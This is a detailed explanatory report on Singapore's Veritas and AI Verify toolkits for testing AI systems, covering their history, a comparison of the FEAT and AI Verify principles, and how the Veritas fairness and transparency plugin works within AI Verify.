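# The Veritas Initiative's contribution to Singapore's AI Verify and the AI Verify Foundation

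## Veritas, AI Verify and the agencies behind them

Veritas and AI Verify are two sets of free, open-source tools from Singapore that companies can voluntarily use to test their own artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, led the work on Veritas, which is for banks, insurers and other financial firms. AI Verify is for companies in any sector. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the agency for telecommunications, media and the digital economy, built it with the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), the data protection authority.

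Singapore most likely had both Veritas and AI Verify because two agencies with different remits took up the same problem, and there was no general AI law. In June 2023, IMDA wrote in a fact sheet, which Microsoft republished in *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation* (2023), that Singapore "does not currently intend to implement general AI regulation". It suggested that governments consider whether existing laws, including sectoral ones, could be enough. MAS wrote for the financial sector, starting in 2018, while IMDA and PDPC wrote for every sector, so a bank in Singapore could have two toolkits for the same credit model. In February 2022, MAS announced a plan to bring the toolkits together, and the Veritas software became a plugin (an add-on package) of AI Verify in 2025.

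### Veritas

Veritas began as a set of principles, without software. In April 2018 MAS gathered financial industry practitioners to write a guide to the responsible use of AI and data analytics (MAS release, *Monetary Authority Of Singapore And Financial Industry To Develop Guidance*, Mondo Visione, 2018). The guide was to cover the whole sector, including small financial technology firms. On 12 November 2018 MAS published the resulting principles of fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency (FEAT) as guidance to strengthen firms' internal governance (MAS release, *Monetary Authority of Singapore Introduces New FEAT Principles*, Mondo Visione, 2018).

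A bank that accepted the FEAT principles still had to work out how to check a particular model against them. In slides for a webinar at Télécom Paris (2021), Li Xuchun named the "practical implementation" of FEAT as the challenge behind Veritas. The planned solution was a standardised, modular method with open-source code.

MAS announced the Veritas consortium on 13 November 2019, the same day Deputy Prime Minister Heng Swee Keat mentioned it in his speech setting out Singapore's National AI Strategy. The Edge Singapore (2019) counted 17 members: MAS, 14 financial institutions, the accounting and consulting firm EY, and SGInnovate, a state-backed investor in technology start-ups. EY worked with MAS on the framework and on metrics for the principles. SGInnovate was to bring in AI experts from abroad, according to the MAS release *Monetary Authority of Singapore partners financial industry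 to create framework*, carried by Mondo Visione.

In the first phase, the consortium covered only fairness, one of the four FEAT headings, in two uses of AI: credit risk scoring, which estimates how likely a borrower is to default, and customer marketing, which picks which customers get an offer. *Singapore's MAS is developing fairness metrics for responsible AI adoptions* (Mulia) lists the firms that joined MAS in this phase: the banks UOB and HSBC, the AI company Element AI, IAG Firemark Labs (the innovation arm of an Australian insurer) and Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation. HSBC led the marketing case (HSBC, 2021). Gradient Institute's case study of the project, *Monetary Authority of Singapore*, describes the methodology, metrics and tools as joint work.

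MAS had expected a report from the consortium in the second half of 2020, according to PR Newswire's *MAS partners financial industry to create framework for responsible use of AI*. The first methods came out on 6 January 2021, and MAS announced them in *Veritas Initiative Addresses Implementation Challenges In The Responsible Use Of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), carried by Mondo Visione. IBS Intelligence reported that they comprised two white papers, which set out a five-part fairness assessment, and code for the two uses. The code was written for those two worked cases and was not yet a general toolkit.

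The toolkit came out in February 2022 with five more white papers. The consortium then had 27 industry players, according to the MAS release carried in The Asian Banker's *MAS-led industry consortium publishes assessment methodologies for responsible use of AI*. The papers extended the method from fairness to all four FEAT headings. They included a checklist for firms to use while developing a system, an enhanced fairness method, and a transparency method. According to OpenGov Asia, firms use the transparency method to decide whether a model's predictions need explaining, to whom (their own staff or outsiders) and in how much detail.

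Veritas Toolkit 1.0 covered much less than the papers did. It automated the fairness metrics, displayed the results, and included plug-ins to connect to a firm's IT systems, according to *MAS-led industry consortium publishes assessment methodologies for responsible use of AI* by the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners. Banks had documents to follow for ethics, accountability and transparency, but no software.

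Toolkit 2.0 closed that gap on 26 June 2023. MAS credited it to a consortium of 31 industry players in a release that Mondo Visione carried as *Monetary Authority Of Singapore-Led Industry Consortium Releases Toolkit For Responsible Use* (2023). The 17 members of 2019 included MAS, so that figure is not exactly comparable with the later counts of industry players. RegTech Analyst's *Singapore's MAS launches Veritas Toolkit 2.0 for responsible AI in FinTech* reported that the new version introduced methods for ethics, accountability and transparency "for the first time". That is right for the software, but the transparency method, at least, had already existed on paper for 16 months.

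The consortium also published a white paper with lessons from seven financial institutions that had built the Veritas method into their own AI governance. Seven is few compared with the consortium's 31 industry players, but their experience is better evidence of use than membership alone. The next steps planned were training and wider adoption, and MAS had already worked with some AI vendors to build the toolkit into products they sell to financial firms, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS-led industry consortium releases Veritas Toolkit version 2.0*.

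### AI Verify

AI Verify also grew out of written guidance. Singapore launched the second edition of its Model AI Governance Framework, which covered all sectors, in Davos in 2020. A self-assessment guide published that January was meant to help organisations compare their internal processes with the framework, and two volumes of case studies followed. In a 2022 background note on the website of MDDI, Singapore's digital ministry, officials explained that they went further because, as AI spread, companies needed to demonstrate responsible practice "in an objective and verifiable way".

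IMDA and PDPC released a pilot version of AI Verify on 26 May 2022, and the minister Josephine Teo announced it at the World Economic Forum in Davos. They called it a minimum viable product, meaning one with just enough features for early users to try. Ten organisations had already tested it or commented on it, according to the joint release in the Ministry of Communications and Information's *Singapore launches worlds first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency* (2022). They included Amazon Web Services, Google, Meta, Microsoft and two banks, DBS and Standard Chartered. Financial firms were therefore involved in AI Verify well before the Veritas software was added to it.

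The pilot then "attracted the interest of over 50 local and multinational companies", according to IMDA's *About artificial intelligence (AI)*. The figure does not show how many of them completed a test. In June 2023 IMDA made the code open source, so anyone could use it or add to it.

AI Verify has two parts. The AI Verify Testing Framework is a set of 11 principles, with criteria and procedures for checking a system against each. The checks are either technical tests or process checks. The AI Verify Toolkit is the software that runs the tests, records the answers and produces a report.

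In a technical test, software runs a model on data and measures the results. For example, a bank might use a model to score loan applicants. A tester feeds the model several thousand past loans with known outcomes, and the software calculates how often it would have rejected women who repaid and how often it would have rejected men who repaid. If the rates differ widely, the report shows the gap as a number.

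A process check is a question about how people built or manage the system. The same bank might have to answer whether a loan officer can overrule the model, and attach the written procedure as evidence. Nobody runs the model to answer that. The bank could have an excellent procedure and a biased model, or the reverse, which is why the toolkit has both kinds of check. (Veritas had a similar mix, with its fairness metrics on one side and its FEAT checklist on the other.)

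Process checks apply to all 11 principles, but IMDA's 2023 fact sheet, as Microsoft republished it, lists technical tests for only three: fairness, explainability (whether people can understand how a model reaches its results) and robustness (how well it copes with unexpected inputs). For the other eight, including security and data governance, a report therefore relied only on a company's answers and documents.

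In 2023, the technical tests worked on common models that sort cases into categories or predict a number, and on most datasets of tables or images. They suited credit models but not chatbots. Since May 2024, the AI Verify Foundation, described below, has offered a separate tool, Project Moonshot, for applications that use large language models.

The toolkit runs inside the company's own computing environment, and the company chooses whether to share the resulting report. IMDA stated that AI Verify sets no ethical standards and cannot guarantee that a system is safe or free of bias. In the pilot, the agencies said AI Verify's purpose was to validate a developer's claims about a system. A company can run the tests itself or bring in an independent tester, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

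### The AI Verify Foundation

IMDA launched the AI Verify Foundation at a conference in Singapore on 7 June 2023, the date on IMDA's *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation* (2023). IMDA reasoned that methods for testing AI were immature and that no single agency had the expertise to develop them. The Foundation would gather code, testing methods and good practice from companies and researchers around the world.

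*About the Foundation* describes the AI Verify Foundation as a not-for-profit body and a wholly owned subsidiary of IMDA. It appears to be a company limited by guarantee, a structure without shareholders that is common among non-profits. This is inferred from a footnote in the foundation's membership charter, which excludes member companies from the rights that Singapore's Companies Act gives to members of such a company, so they are members only by contract.

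The Foundation has two classes of members, premier and general. The seven founding premier members were IMDA, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Red Hat, Salesforce and Aicadium, an AI company owned by the state investor Temasek. In IMDA's *What the Premier Members of AI Verify Foundation have to say*, Aicadium's Liu Feng-Yuan called technical audits and third-party test laboratories an essential part of the field.

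Each premier member appoints one representative to a governing committee, and each representative has one vote. General members have no vote on the committee. The committee gives guidance on strategy and membership and sets the direction of the Foundation's product roadmap. A decision needs two-thirds of the representatives present and a majority of votes, and the chair breaks ties. Meetings are confidential unless the committee decides otherwise.

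On paper, the companies could outvote IMDA on the roadmap, but most of the committee's powers are advisory, and IMDA owns the organisation the committee advises. The charter's phrase "neutral platform" describes the open-source code, which anyone may take and change, better than it describes the ownership.

The Foundation now lists nine premier members. AWS, Dell and the AI testing company Resaro have joined, and Aicadium is no longer on the list. The number of general members is less certain. *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation* (PR Newswire, 2023), IMDA's release of 7 June, gives more than 60 at the launch, including DBS, Meta and Singapore Airlines, but the copy Microsoft posted five days later gives more than 50. The latest figure, over 180, comes from *AI Verify & Testing Ecosystem*, an undated page by the consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions. The page's count of nine premier members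 matches the Foundation's own list, but the general-member figure is best treated as approximate.

MAS is on neither list of premier members, so it had no vote at the launch and has none now. It also does not appear in IMDA's launch release or the Foundation's account of its ownership. The charter allows observers and non-voting representatives, so MAS could in principle attend as either. Its documented connection with AI Verify is through the Veritas software, and MAS released Toolkit 2.0 under its own name 19 days after the Foundation opened.

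In May 2026 the Foundation announced a programme to accredit firms that test AI systems for others, as EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) reported. In October IMDA included an accreditation scheme of this kind among three safety initiatives, according to AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026). Accreditation lasts 12 months and covers only technical testing, not a firm's ability to review processes and documents.

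### Timeline

| Date | Veritas | AI Verify |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November 2018 | MAS publishes the FEAT principles | |
| 13 November 2019 | MAS announces the Veritas consortium | |
| 6 January 2021 | First fairness method, with code for two uses | |
| February 2022 | Five white papers and Toolkit 1.0 (fairness only) | |
| 26 May 2022 | | IMDA and PDPC release the pilot version |
| 7 June 2023 | | IMDA opens the source code and launches the Foundation |
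| 26 June 2023 | Toolkit 2.0 (all four FEAT headings) | |
| April 2025, by the Foundation's dating | Veritas software joins AI Verify | AI Verify gains tests for financial firms |

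## How the FEAT principles compare with the AI Verify principles

Fairness, accountability and transparency appear in both FEAT and AI Verify, but their detailed principles only partly match. Of the 14 individual principles under FEAT's four headings, five have a close counterpart in AI Verify, seven have a partial one and two have none. AI Verify also covers several technical subjects, such as security and robustness, that FEAT does not name.

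### The two sets of principles

An annex to *Big data, machine learning, consumer protection and privacy*, published by the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), reprints the FEAT principles. The principles apply to decisions a firm makes with AI or data analytics, so they cover a traditional statistical credit score as well as a neural network.

The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework*, in its 2025 edition, has these 11 principles:

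- **Transparency:** giving people affected by a system the information they need to understand the outcome.
- **Explainability:** being able to assess what led to a decision.
- **Repeatability and reproducibility:** getting consistent results, including when an independent party repeats the work.
- **Safety:** preventing harm to people, particularly physical harm.
- **Security:** protecting the system and its data from unauthorised access, changes or disruption.
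- **Robustness:** coping with attacks and unexpected inputs.
- **Fairness:** avoiding unintended and inappropriate discrimination.
- **Data governance:** managing the quality, origin and lawful use of data.
- **Accountability:** having people and structures responsible for the system.
- **Human agency and oversight:** keeping people able to step in and override the system.
- **Inclusive growth, societal and environmental well-being:** using AI to benefit people and the planet.

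Each AI Verify principle comes with desired outcomes, steps for reaching them and the evidence a company should keep. FEAT is much shorter. Its four fairness principles take up four sentences, while AI Verify has 11 fairness checks.

The AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024) matches AI Verify to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. An annex from the Future of Privacy Forum (2024) does the same for the risk framework of NIST, the US standards agency. The table below compares FEAT with AI Verify. "Close" means that a company completing the AI Verify checks would produce most of the evidence it needs for the FEAT principle, "partial" means it would produce some, and "absent" means that no check directly covers the principle. These ratings are unofficial judgements about the wording.

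| FEAT heading | FEAT principle, in brief | Nearest AI Verify checks | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | No systematic disadvantage to people or groups unless the firm can justify it | Fairness: compare error rates between groups | Partial |
| Fairness | A justification for using personal attributes as inputs | Security: assess the need for sensitive data | Partial |
| Fairness | Regular review of data and models for accuracy, relevance and unintentional bias | Fairness, robustness, data governance | Close |
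| Fairness | Regular review of decisions, so that models behave as intended | Robustness, human oversight | Close |
| Ethics | Use of AI in line with the firm's own ethical standards | Accountability: align AI policy with other policies | Partial |
| Ethics | Ethical standards at least as high as for human decisions | None | Absent |
| Accountability (internal) | Approval by an appropriate internal authority | Accountability, human oversight | Close |
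| Accountability (internal) | Responsibility for bought-in models as well as the firm's own | Accountability: assess suppliers and set out who is responsible | Partial |
| Accountability (internal) | Management and board awareness of AI use | Accountability, human oversight: governance committee and escalation | Partial |
| Accountability (external) | Channels for customers to enquire, appeal and request a review | Accountability, transparency, human oversight: recourse and disputes | Partial |
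| Accountability (external) | Use of verified extra data from the customer in a review | None | Absent |
| Transparency | Proactive disclosure that the firm uses AI | Transparency | Close |
| Transparency | Explanation, on request, of the data used and its effect on the decision | Transparency, explainability | Close |
| Transparency | Explanation, on request, of the decision's consequences for the customer | Transparency: general information on impact and risks | Partial |

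### Fairness

Under FEAT, a firm may put a group at a disadvantage if it can justify the decision. Lenders and insurers need this allowance because they have to treat people differently according to risk. The French banking and insurance supervisor, ACPR (2026), says this causes difficulty because sensitive attributes often correlate with the risks that firms observe. FEAT therefore has separate tests for results and inputs. Even if a model's results look even across groups, the firm still has to justify each personal attribute it uses.

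AI Verify's fairness checks mainly cover measurement and data. A company identifies the sensitive features and the groups they define, picks a fairness metric and compares the model's error rates between groups. The company also checks whether the training data represent the people the system will serve. Where feasible, it consults affected communities on what "fair" should mean, a step that is not in the FEAT principles.

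None of the fairness checks requires the company to justify its use of a sensitive feature. The closest check is under security, where a company can record that it assessed the need for sensitive data when choosing a model. That check addresses the risk of holding the data, so a company could satisfy it without considering whether using the feature is fair to borrowers.

The AI Verify Foundation defines fairness by the company's "intended definition of fairness", so two banks could test the same model against different standards. FEAT similarly leaves firms to judge what is "justified", although it makes it harder for them to avoid giving a reason.

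Five of AI Verify's 11 fairness checks apply only to traditional AI, the kind that scores or classifies. A bank testing a generative AI chatbot therefore has six fairness checks to complete, which don't include identifying sensitive features or consulting affected communities.

### Accountability and human oversight

AI Verify defines accountability as a matter of internal management. Its checks cover AI policies, governance committees, staff training, incident handling, access rights, supplier contracts and the safe retirement of old systems. They are far more detailed than FEAT on internal controls and place more weight on dividing responsibility between a company and its suppliers. Under FEAT, the financial firm is accountable for a model regardless of who built it.

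FEAT's external accountability concerns the customer. If a model rejects someone's loan application, that person should be able to query the decision, appeal it and have the firm review it. The reviewer should take into account any new, verified information the applicant supplies, such as proof of a higher salary.

AI Verify covers parts of this under several headings. Under accountability, companies set up "mechanisms for recourse". Under transparency, they give outsiders a way to report harm. The fairness checks mention redress "if feasible", and the human oversight checks include an escalation process for disputes about an AI decision. Together these come fairly close to an appeal route. But no check requires the company to consider new evidence from the customer, so a bank could have a complaints form and a dispute log and still fall short of FEAT.

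FEAT has no separate heading for human oversight. Under AI Verify, the people who review a model should be different from those who train and deploy it. Companies also define when a person must be involved, and consider designing the system to pass uncertain cases to a human reviewer. A bank already needs some of this oversight for FEAT, because people have to approve the model and hear appeals.

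### Transparency and explainability

Transparency in FEAT corresponds to two AI Verify principles, transparency and explainability. Telling customers that the bank uses AI falls under transparency. Explaining how a customer's data affected a decision involves both, because the bank has to work out which inputs mattered before it can tell the customer.

The FEAT and AI Verify principles differ, however, in who the explanations are for. AI Verify's principle covers explanations for people who use the system to make or carry out a decision, such as loan officers. Its technical test produces figures for how much each input contributed. A rejected borrower would probably learn little from a chart of those figures, so the bank would still have to explain them plainly.

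AI Verify's transparency checks go further than FEAT in one respect. They include telling affected people which factors led to a decision and whether a machine made all or part of it, while under FEAT, firms need only give such explanations on request. However, AI Verify qualifies its transparency outcome with "where possible" and lists intellectual property, safety and system integrity as reasons for withholding information.

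The agencies have changed how they classify transparency. In a design paper for the testing framework, PDPC (2021) grouped it with accountability and human oversight, as part of managing a system. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report* puts it in its own group, which is closer to its position in FEAT.

### What FEAT does not name

FEAT does not mention robustness, security, safety or reproducibility by name. Its reviews for accuracy and intended behaviour overlap with robustness. However, AI Verify's robustness test adds noise to the data to see whether accuracy falls, and a bank could carry out FEAT's reviews without doing this. FEAT also does not mention keeping the code, data and settings for each version of a model so that someone else can reproduce it.

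Other MAS documents fill most of these gaps. According to the legal commentary publisher Mondaq, MAS considers it good practice for banks developing AI to focus on robustness, stability, reproducibility and auditability. The same recommendations include rating each use of AI by its effect on customers, its complexity and how much the bank relies on it. AI Verify's safety checks include a similar rating.

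MAS went further on 7 October 2026, when it issued guidelines on AI risk management for all financial institutions and all forms of AI (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*). Firms have until October 2028 to meet the expectations for an AI system's life cycle, a year longer than for oversight and risk management systems, according to Digital Policy Alert. The draft had listed testing, cyber security and reproducibility among the life cycle controls, according to the compliance firm Waystone (2026). Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* describes the draft as complementing FEAT. The draft also built on MAS's existing frameworks for technology risk, outsourcing and model risk, according to Bird & Bird's *Singapore*.

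Comparing FEAT alone with AI Verify therefore understates what MAS expects of a bank. The clearest remaining gap is AI Verify's principle on inclusive growth and well-being, under which companies consider effects on jobs and measure energy and water use. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists the key expectations as clear oversight, life cycle risk management, control of third-party AI and proportionate application. The list does not include social benefit or environmental impact.

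### A lender that uses marital status

Suppose a lender's credit model uses marital status, and unmarried applicants get fewer loans as a result.

Under FEAT, the lender must first justify using marital status. The obvious way to do this is to compare the model with and without it. If the full model identifies 71 of every 100 borrowers who later default, and the version without marital status identifies 70, the lender has a weak case. If the version without it identifies only 55, the case is stronger, though the lender should still check whether using income or existing debt instead could predict default just as well. FEAT sets no minimum gain in accuracy.

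The lender must then justify any systematic disadvantage to unmarried applicants. It should review the model regularly, and tell applicants who ask that it used their marital status and how this affected the decision. If the lender's records wrongly list an applicant as single, the applicant should be able to appeal and submit a marriage certificate.

Under AI Verify, the lender would start by deciding whether marital status is a sensitive feature. The framework's examples are religion, nationality, birthplace, gender and race. It also refers companies to Singapore's fair employment guidelines and the UK Equality Act, both of which cover marital status. But the Singapore guidelines are about employment and the British act's rules on services leave out marriage, so for a loan the lender has to decide for itself.

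If the lender treats marital status as sensitive, it compares error rates for married and unmarried applicants. It also runs a counterfactual assessment, changing only the marital status on an application to see whether the decision changes. Where feasible, it consults the people affected. The lender could do all of this, find a large gap and document it properly without explaining why it needed marital status. The AI Verify Foundation (2023) describes the process as having no pass or fail.

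Deleting marital status from the model's inputs would remove the need to justify using it, but the results could still be unequal because joint accounts or the number of dependants can reveal much the same information. The ACPR considers simply leaving out sensitive variables largely obsolete. To check for a remaining gap in results, the lender needs to know the marital status of at least some applicants, even if the model doesn't use it. AI Verify's group comparison is useful evidence for FEAT on this point.

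### Influence or common sources

FEAT came first, but that does not show that it influenced AI Verify. The AI Verify Foundation describes its framework as consistent with those of ASEAN (the Southeast Asian bloc), the European Union, the OECD and the US, but does not list FEAT among them.

AI Verify's wording also seems to draw on international sources. Its text on inclusive growth repeats the OECD's 2019 AI principle on the subject almost word for word. Its phrases "human agency and oversight" and "societal and environmental well-being" are headings in the ethics guidelines that an EU expert group published the same year. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework is another documented predecessor, since officials presented AI Verify as the next step after it.

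The OECD principles cannot have shaped FEAT, which MAS published six months earlier. A Singaporean source is more plausible. PwC's *Building Trust in AI and Data Analytics* (2018) cites an earlier PDPC discussion paper on AI, and PDPC later helped build AI Verify. PwC also calls the FEAT principles "generally accepted", which suggests that MAS was collecting ideas already in circulation. A shared background is therefore likely, but this does not prove that MAS took any particular principle from PDPC.

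Google's work with Veritas is a good example of how principles can overlap with FEAT without coming from it. Google mapped its own AI principles to the FEAT assessment methods for a system that detects payment fraud in India. It had published those principles in June 2018, five months before FEAT. They included avoiding unfair bias and being accountable to people, which have clear equivalents in FEAT, as well as safety and privacy, which FEAT does not name.

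Transparency is also hard in fraud detection, because a payment company that explained exactly why it had blocked a transaction could help a fraudster avoid detection next time. AI Verify's exception for system integrity fits this problem well, but a company following FEAT has to work out how to give an honest customer a useful explanation without revealing how to evade the system.

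## How the Veritas Toolkit became part of the AI Verify Toolkit

MAS and IMDA took about three years to bring their toolkits together. The result is a plugin that runs the Veritas fairness and transparency tests and converts their output into a form that AI Verify can include in a report. The AI Verify Toolkit now has the Veritas checklists alongside its own.

### From plan to release

MAS announced Veritas Toolkit 1.0 on 4 February 2022, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners. In the announcement, a copy of which is on Mondo Visione, MAS briefly mentioned that it was working with IMDA and PDPC to include the toolkit in PDPC's testing framework for trustworthy AI. This was almost certainly the framework that became AI Verify, as the two agencies released their pilot less than four months later. Two members of the Veritas consortium, the consulting firm Accenture and Bank of China, developed version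 one of the toolkit with support from BNY Mellon, HSBC, Standard Chartered and UOB.

The AI Verify source code probably contained no Veritas software when IMDA opened it in June 2023. The AI Verify Foundation's *Introduction* to version 2.0 of the toolkit lists the Veritas integration as a new feature. The integration still seems to have been unfinished in May 2024, when TechNode Global's report on the launch of Project Moonshot included it among the projects the Foundation had recently taken on.

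Neither MAS nor IMDA seems to have explained the delay. Part of the reason may be that Veritas was still changing. piwheels' *veritastool* (2021), a page on a site that repackages Python software, lists five versions from the last five days of March 2023 alone and the last version in late April. AI Verify was then rebuilt. piwheels' *aiverify-test-engine* (2024) dates the first trial version of the new base library, the shared code on which the plugins run, to 6 November 2024. Waiting for that library before converting Veritas would have made sense, but about 18 months of the delay still have no obvious technical reason.

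The AI testing company Resaro helped to complete the integration. It describes its work on AI Verify Toolkit 2.0 as adding test algorithms, simplifying installation and improving the user experience. The plugin's page, AI Verify's *Veritas Toolkit*, lists AI Verify, MAS Veritas and Resaro as developers but does not specify who wrote what. Resaro tests AI systems for clients, so it has a commercial interest in a free toolkit that banks and regulators accept.

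MAS, the Foundation and Resaro launched the integration at an event in Singapore for people who build or oversee AI in finance. The AI Verify Foundation's *Veritas, AI Verify, and Beyond* gives no date for the event, but it was online by 31 May 2025. It describes the toolkit as "now live" but refers to an "upcoming public release", so the event may have come slightly before the plugin was generally available. According to piwheels, version 2.0.0 of the base library came out on 17 April 2025, which fits the Foundation's April date for the integration.

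### What the plugin needs

To run the plugin, a bank supplies its model, test data and the true outcomes for those data, such as whether each borrower repaid. The example on the plugin's page also uses the model's training data. The AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 quick start guide* does not include training data in its general list of files for AI Verify tests. An outside tester may therefore need more data from the bank for Veritas than for AI Verify's other tests.

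The bank then chooses which groups to compare. In the credit scoring example, these are groups by sex and by marital status. The user labels one group in each pair "privileged" and the other "unprivileged". The software does not identify which groups might be at a disadvantage, so it would miss a gap between age groups if nobody entered age as a feature to check.

There are worked examples for credit scoring, customer marketing and insurance underwriting, and general ones for models that sort cases into categories or predict a number. The user also selects a performance measure, such as accuracy, and a fairness measure. If the user leaves the latter on automatic, the tool picks one. Other settings cover whether the main concern is eligibility, whether the priority is a benefit, and how serious the impact is. Their names suggest that they guide the automatic choice.

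### Measuring a gap between groups

The first function, *evaluate*, calculates all the performance and fairness measures and highlights the main ones. One common fairness measure compares true positive rates. Among people who would repay a loan, the true positive rate is the share the model approves.

Suppose a bank tests its model on 100 men and 100 women who would all repay. The model approves 80 of the men and 60 of the women:

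- True positive rate for men: 80 ÷ 100 = 0.80
- True positive rate for women: 60 ÷ 100 = 0.60
- Difference: 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20
- Ratio: 0.60 ÷ 0.80 = 0.75

A creditworthy woman is therefore three-quarters as likely to get a loan as a creditworthy man. The bank could also measure mistaken rejections with the false negative rate. The model wrongly rejects 20 of the men and 40 of the women, so the difference is again 0.20, but the ratio is now 2, meaning that a creditworthy woman is twice as likely to be wrongly rejected. A bank that reports only one of these ratios can make the gap look smaller or larger, so it helps to give the underlying rates as well.

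The plugin's example sets a fairness threshold of 80, but AI Verify does not explain on that page how the tool applies it. The number resembles the "four-fifths rule" in US employment guidelines, which treats a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign. By that standard, 0.75 would fall just short. But the US rule compares the share of applicants selected from each group, not true positive rates, and the tool may work differently. A bank should find out what the threshold does before it relies on a "fair" or "unfair" result.

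The data can also be misleading. A bank usually learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. If its loan officers used to be stricter with women, the women in its records are probably safer borrowers than those it turned away. The test would then provide little information about the rejected women, who may be the ones the bank most needs to know about.

### Finding causes and trying fixes

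Once the bank has found a gap, the *tradeoff* function compares fairness with performance. Many credit models give each applicant a score, and the bank approves everyone above a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off for women until the model approves 80 of the 100 would close the gap in the example, but the bank would probably also approve some women who will default. The function helps the bank see how much performance it would give up for a smaller gap, though the bank still has to decide whether that is acceptable.

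The *feature importance* function tests the sensitive features by leaving them out one at a time. The lender using marital status needed this comparison to justify doing so under FEAT, and it is perhaps the most useful thing Veritas brought to AI Verify.

Excluding sex as a variable may not close the gap. The *root cause* function identifies the variables that contribute most to it. In the loan example, it might identify years of continuous employment, which career breaks can reduce. Despite its name, the function can show which inputs drive the gap but not why those inputs differ between men and women. The bank has to judge whether employment history helps predict default or mainly penalises people who took time off to raise children.

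The *mitigate* function offers three ways to reduce the gap, which the plugin labels "reweigh", "correlation" and "threshold". Reweighing usually gives some past cases more influence when training the model. Correlation methods typically weaken the link between a sensitive feature and the other inputs. The threshold method changes the cut-off, possibly to a different one for each group. Separate cut-offs could raise the women's true positive rate to 0.80 without retraining the model, but the bank would then treat a man and a woman with the same score differently, which may be illegal in some countries.

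Finally, *explain* runs the transparency tests, which cover four kinds of analysis:

- Global interpretability: which inputs matter most across all applicants.
- Local interpretability: which inputs mattered for one applicant.
- Partial dependence: how the average prediction changes as one input changes, such as the credit limit.
- Permutation importance: how much worse the model performs after the software shuffles the values of one input.

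The local analysis is the closest to the explanation a rejected borrower can ask for under FEAT. In the plugin's example, the user requests it for two records, so a bank would have to run it again for each customer who wanted an explanation.

### Turning the results into a report

The *compile* function runs any steps the user has skipped and gathers the results in one file. A separate function converts the file to the AI Verify format. The user can then upload the results to the portal, AI Verify's web interface, and combine them with checklist answers in a report. The converter also accepts result files from the old Veritas Toolkit, so a bank can bring earlier results into AI Verify without repeating the tests.

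This division suits how banks often organise the work. A data scientist can experiment with the settings in a notebook, a document that mixes code and results, and then run the final version from the command line. Meanwhile, compliance staff can fill in the checklists. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Toolkit* presents this parallel work as one of the toolkit's main features.

Part of the example in the plugin's instructions still loads code under the old package's name. The sample command for the credit model sets the use case to "base_regression", which is for predicting a number, but describes the model as a classifier. Someone who copied the examples exactly could run into errors.

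### Two sets of checklists

AI Verify's process checks and the Veritas checklists remain separate, so a bank that has completed the AI Verify checks has not necessarily completed the Veritas checklists. The AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features* counts 85 criteria across AI Verify's 11 checklists and refers users to a separate guide for the Veritas checklists. The two sets overlap on fairness, transparency and accountability, so a bank that uses both will probably have to answer some similar questions twice.

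Of the 85 criteria, 15 cover reproducibility, 14 cover security and one covers explainability, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *8. Complete Process Checklist*. For each criterion, the company answers "yes", "no" or "not applicable". A "yes" means the company has implemented the criterion and has documents to prove it. The company gives its reasons for either of the other two answers. The standard summary report for classification models requires all 11 checklists, but a bank that wants to present only its Veritas results can design its own report.

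The toolkit's checks may also be out of date. They include nine on safety, while the AI Verify Foundation's page on the current testing framework lists 17. The Foundation updated the framework, mainly to cover generative AI, on 29 May 2025, after the first release of Toolkit 2.0. A bank should check which edition it is using before comparing its report with another company's.

The plugin's functions measure only fairness and transparency, although MAS presented Veritas Toolkit 2.0 as covering all four FEAT headings. Only checklists cover ethics and accountability. The software can provide evidence for about five of the 14 FEAT principles: the four on fairness, and the one on explaining how a customer's data affected a decision. For the other nine, the bank has to rely on documents and people's judgement. Software cannot measure whether a board knows about the bank's AI, or whether a customer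 has a real chance to appeal. Even on fairness, it cannot determine whether a disadvantage it measures is justified.

### What each toolkit gained

AI Verify already had tests for fairness and explainability. The table compares them with the Veritas plugin.

| Task | AI Verify's other tests | Veritas plugin |
|---|---|---|
| Compare error rates between groups | Yes | Yes |
| Show how predictions change with one input | Yes, by two methods | Yes, by partial dependence |
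| Show how much each input contributes | Yes, using Shapley values | Yes, overall and for one person |
| Test the model without a sensitive feature | Not listed | Yes |
| Find the inputs behind a fairness gap | Not listed | Yes |
| Try ways to reduce the gap | Not listed | Yes |
| Test robustness to altered data | Yes | No |

Shapley values divide a prediction among the inputs according to how much each one contributed. The two methods in the second row are partial dependence and accumulated local effects. The latter adds up small changes in the prediction as an input rises.

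Veritas therefore mostly added ways to investigate and reduce a gap, as well as examples that a bank or insurer can adapt. Finance users gained robustness tests, AI Verify's reports and its checklists on subjects that FEAT does not name, such as security. They could have used AI Verify separately before, but they would have had to add the Veritas results to its reports themselves.

The AI Verify Foundation also says that a configuration process that used to take 15 minutes now takes two lines of code and under two minutes. The Foundation's figure comes from a demonstration by Resaro's Timothy Lin, and it does not describe how the time was measured. The old Veritas tool already installed with one command, according to *Veritas Toolkit* on PyPI, the main public library of Python software, so much of the saving may have come from simplifying AI Verify's set-up. Saving 13 minutes also makes little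 difference compared with the time a bank needs to prepare its data and fill in 85 checks.

Several tools in Veritas and the rest of AI Verify still overlap. The Foundation's PyPI account has 13 packages, including the Veritas plugin and separate tools for fairness, Shapley values and partial dependence. AI Verify also has a guide for choosing a fairness measure, the Fairness Tree, in addition to the automatic choice in Veritas. A bank that runs both fairness tests could get two main fairness figures for the same model.

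There is still a reason to keep both. The AI Verify Foundation's *Fairness Tests* describes a tool that can compare combined groups, such as married men and married women. The Veritas example enters sex and marital status separately. If a model treats single men and married women well but treats single women badly, separate averages for sex and marital status could hide much of the problem.

### Which version to use

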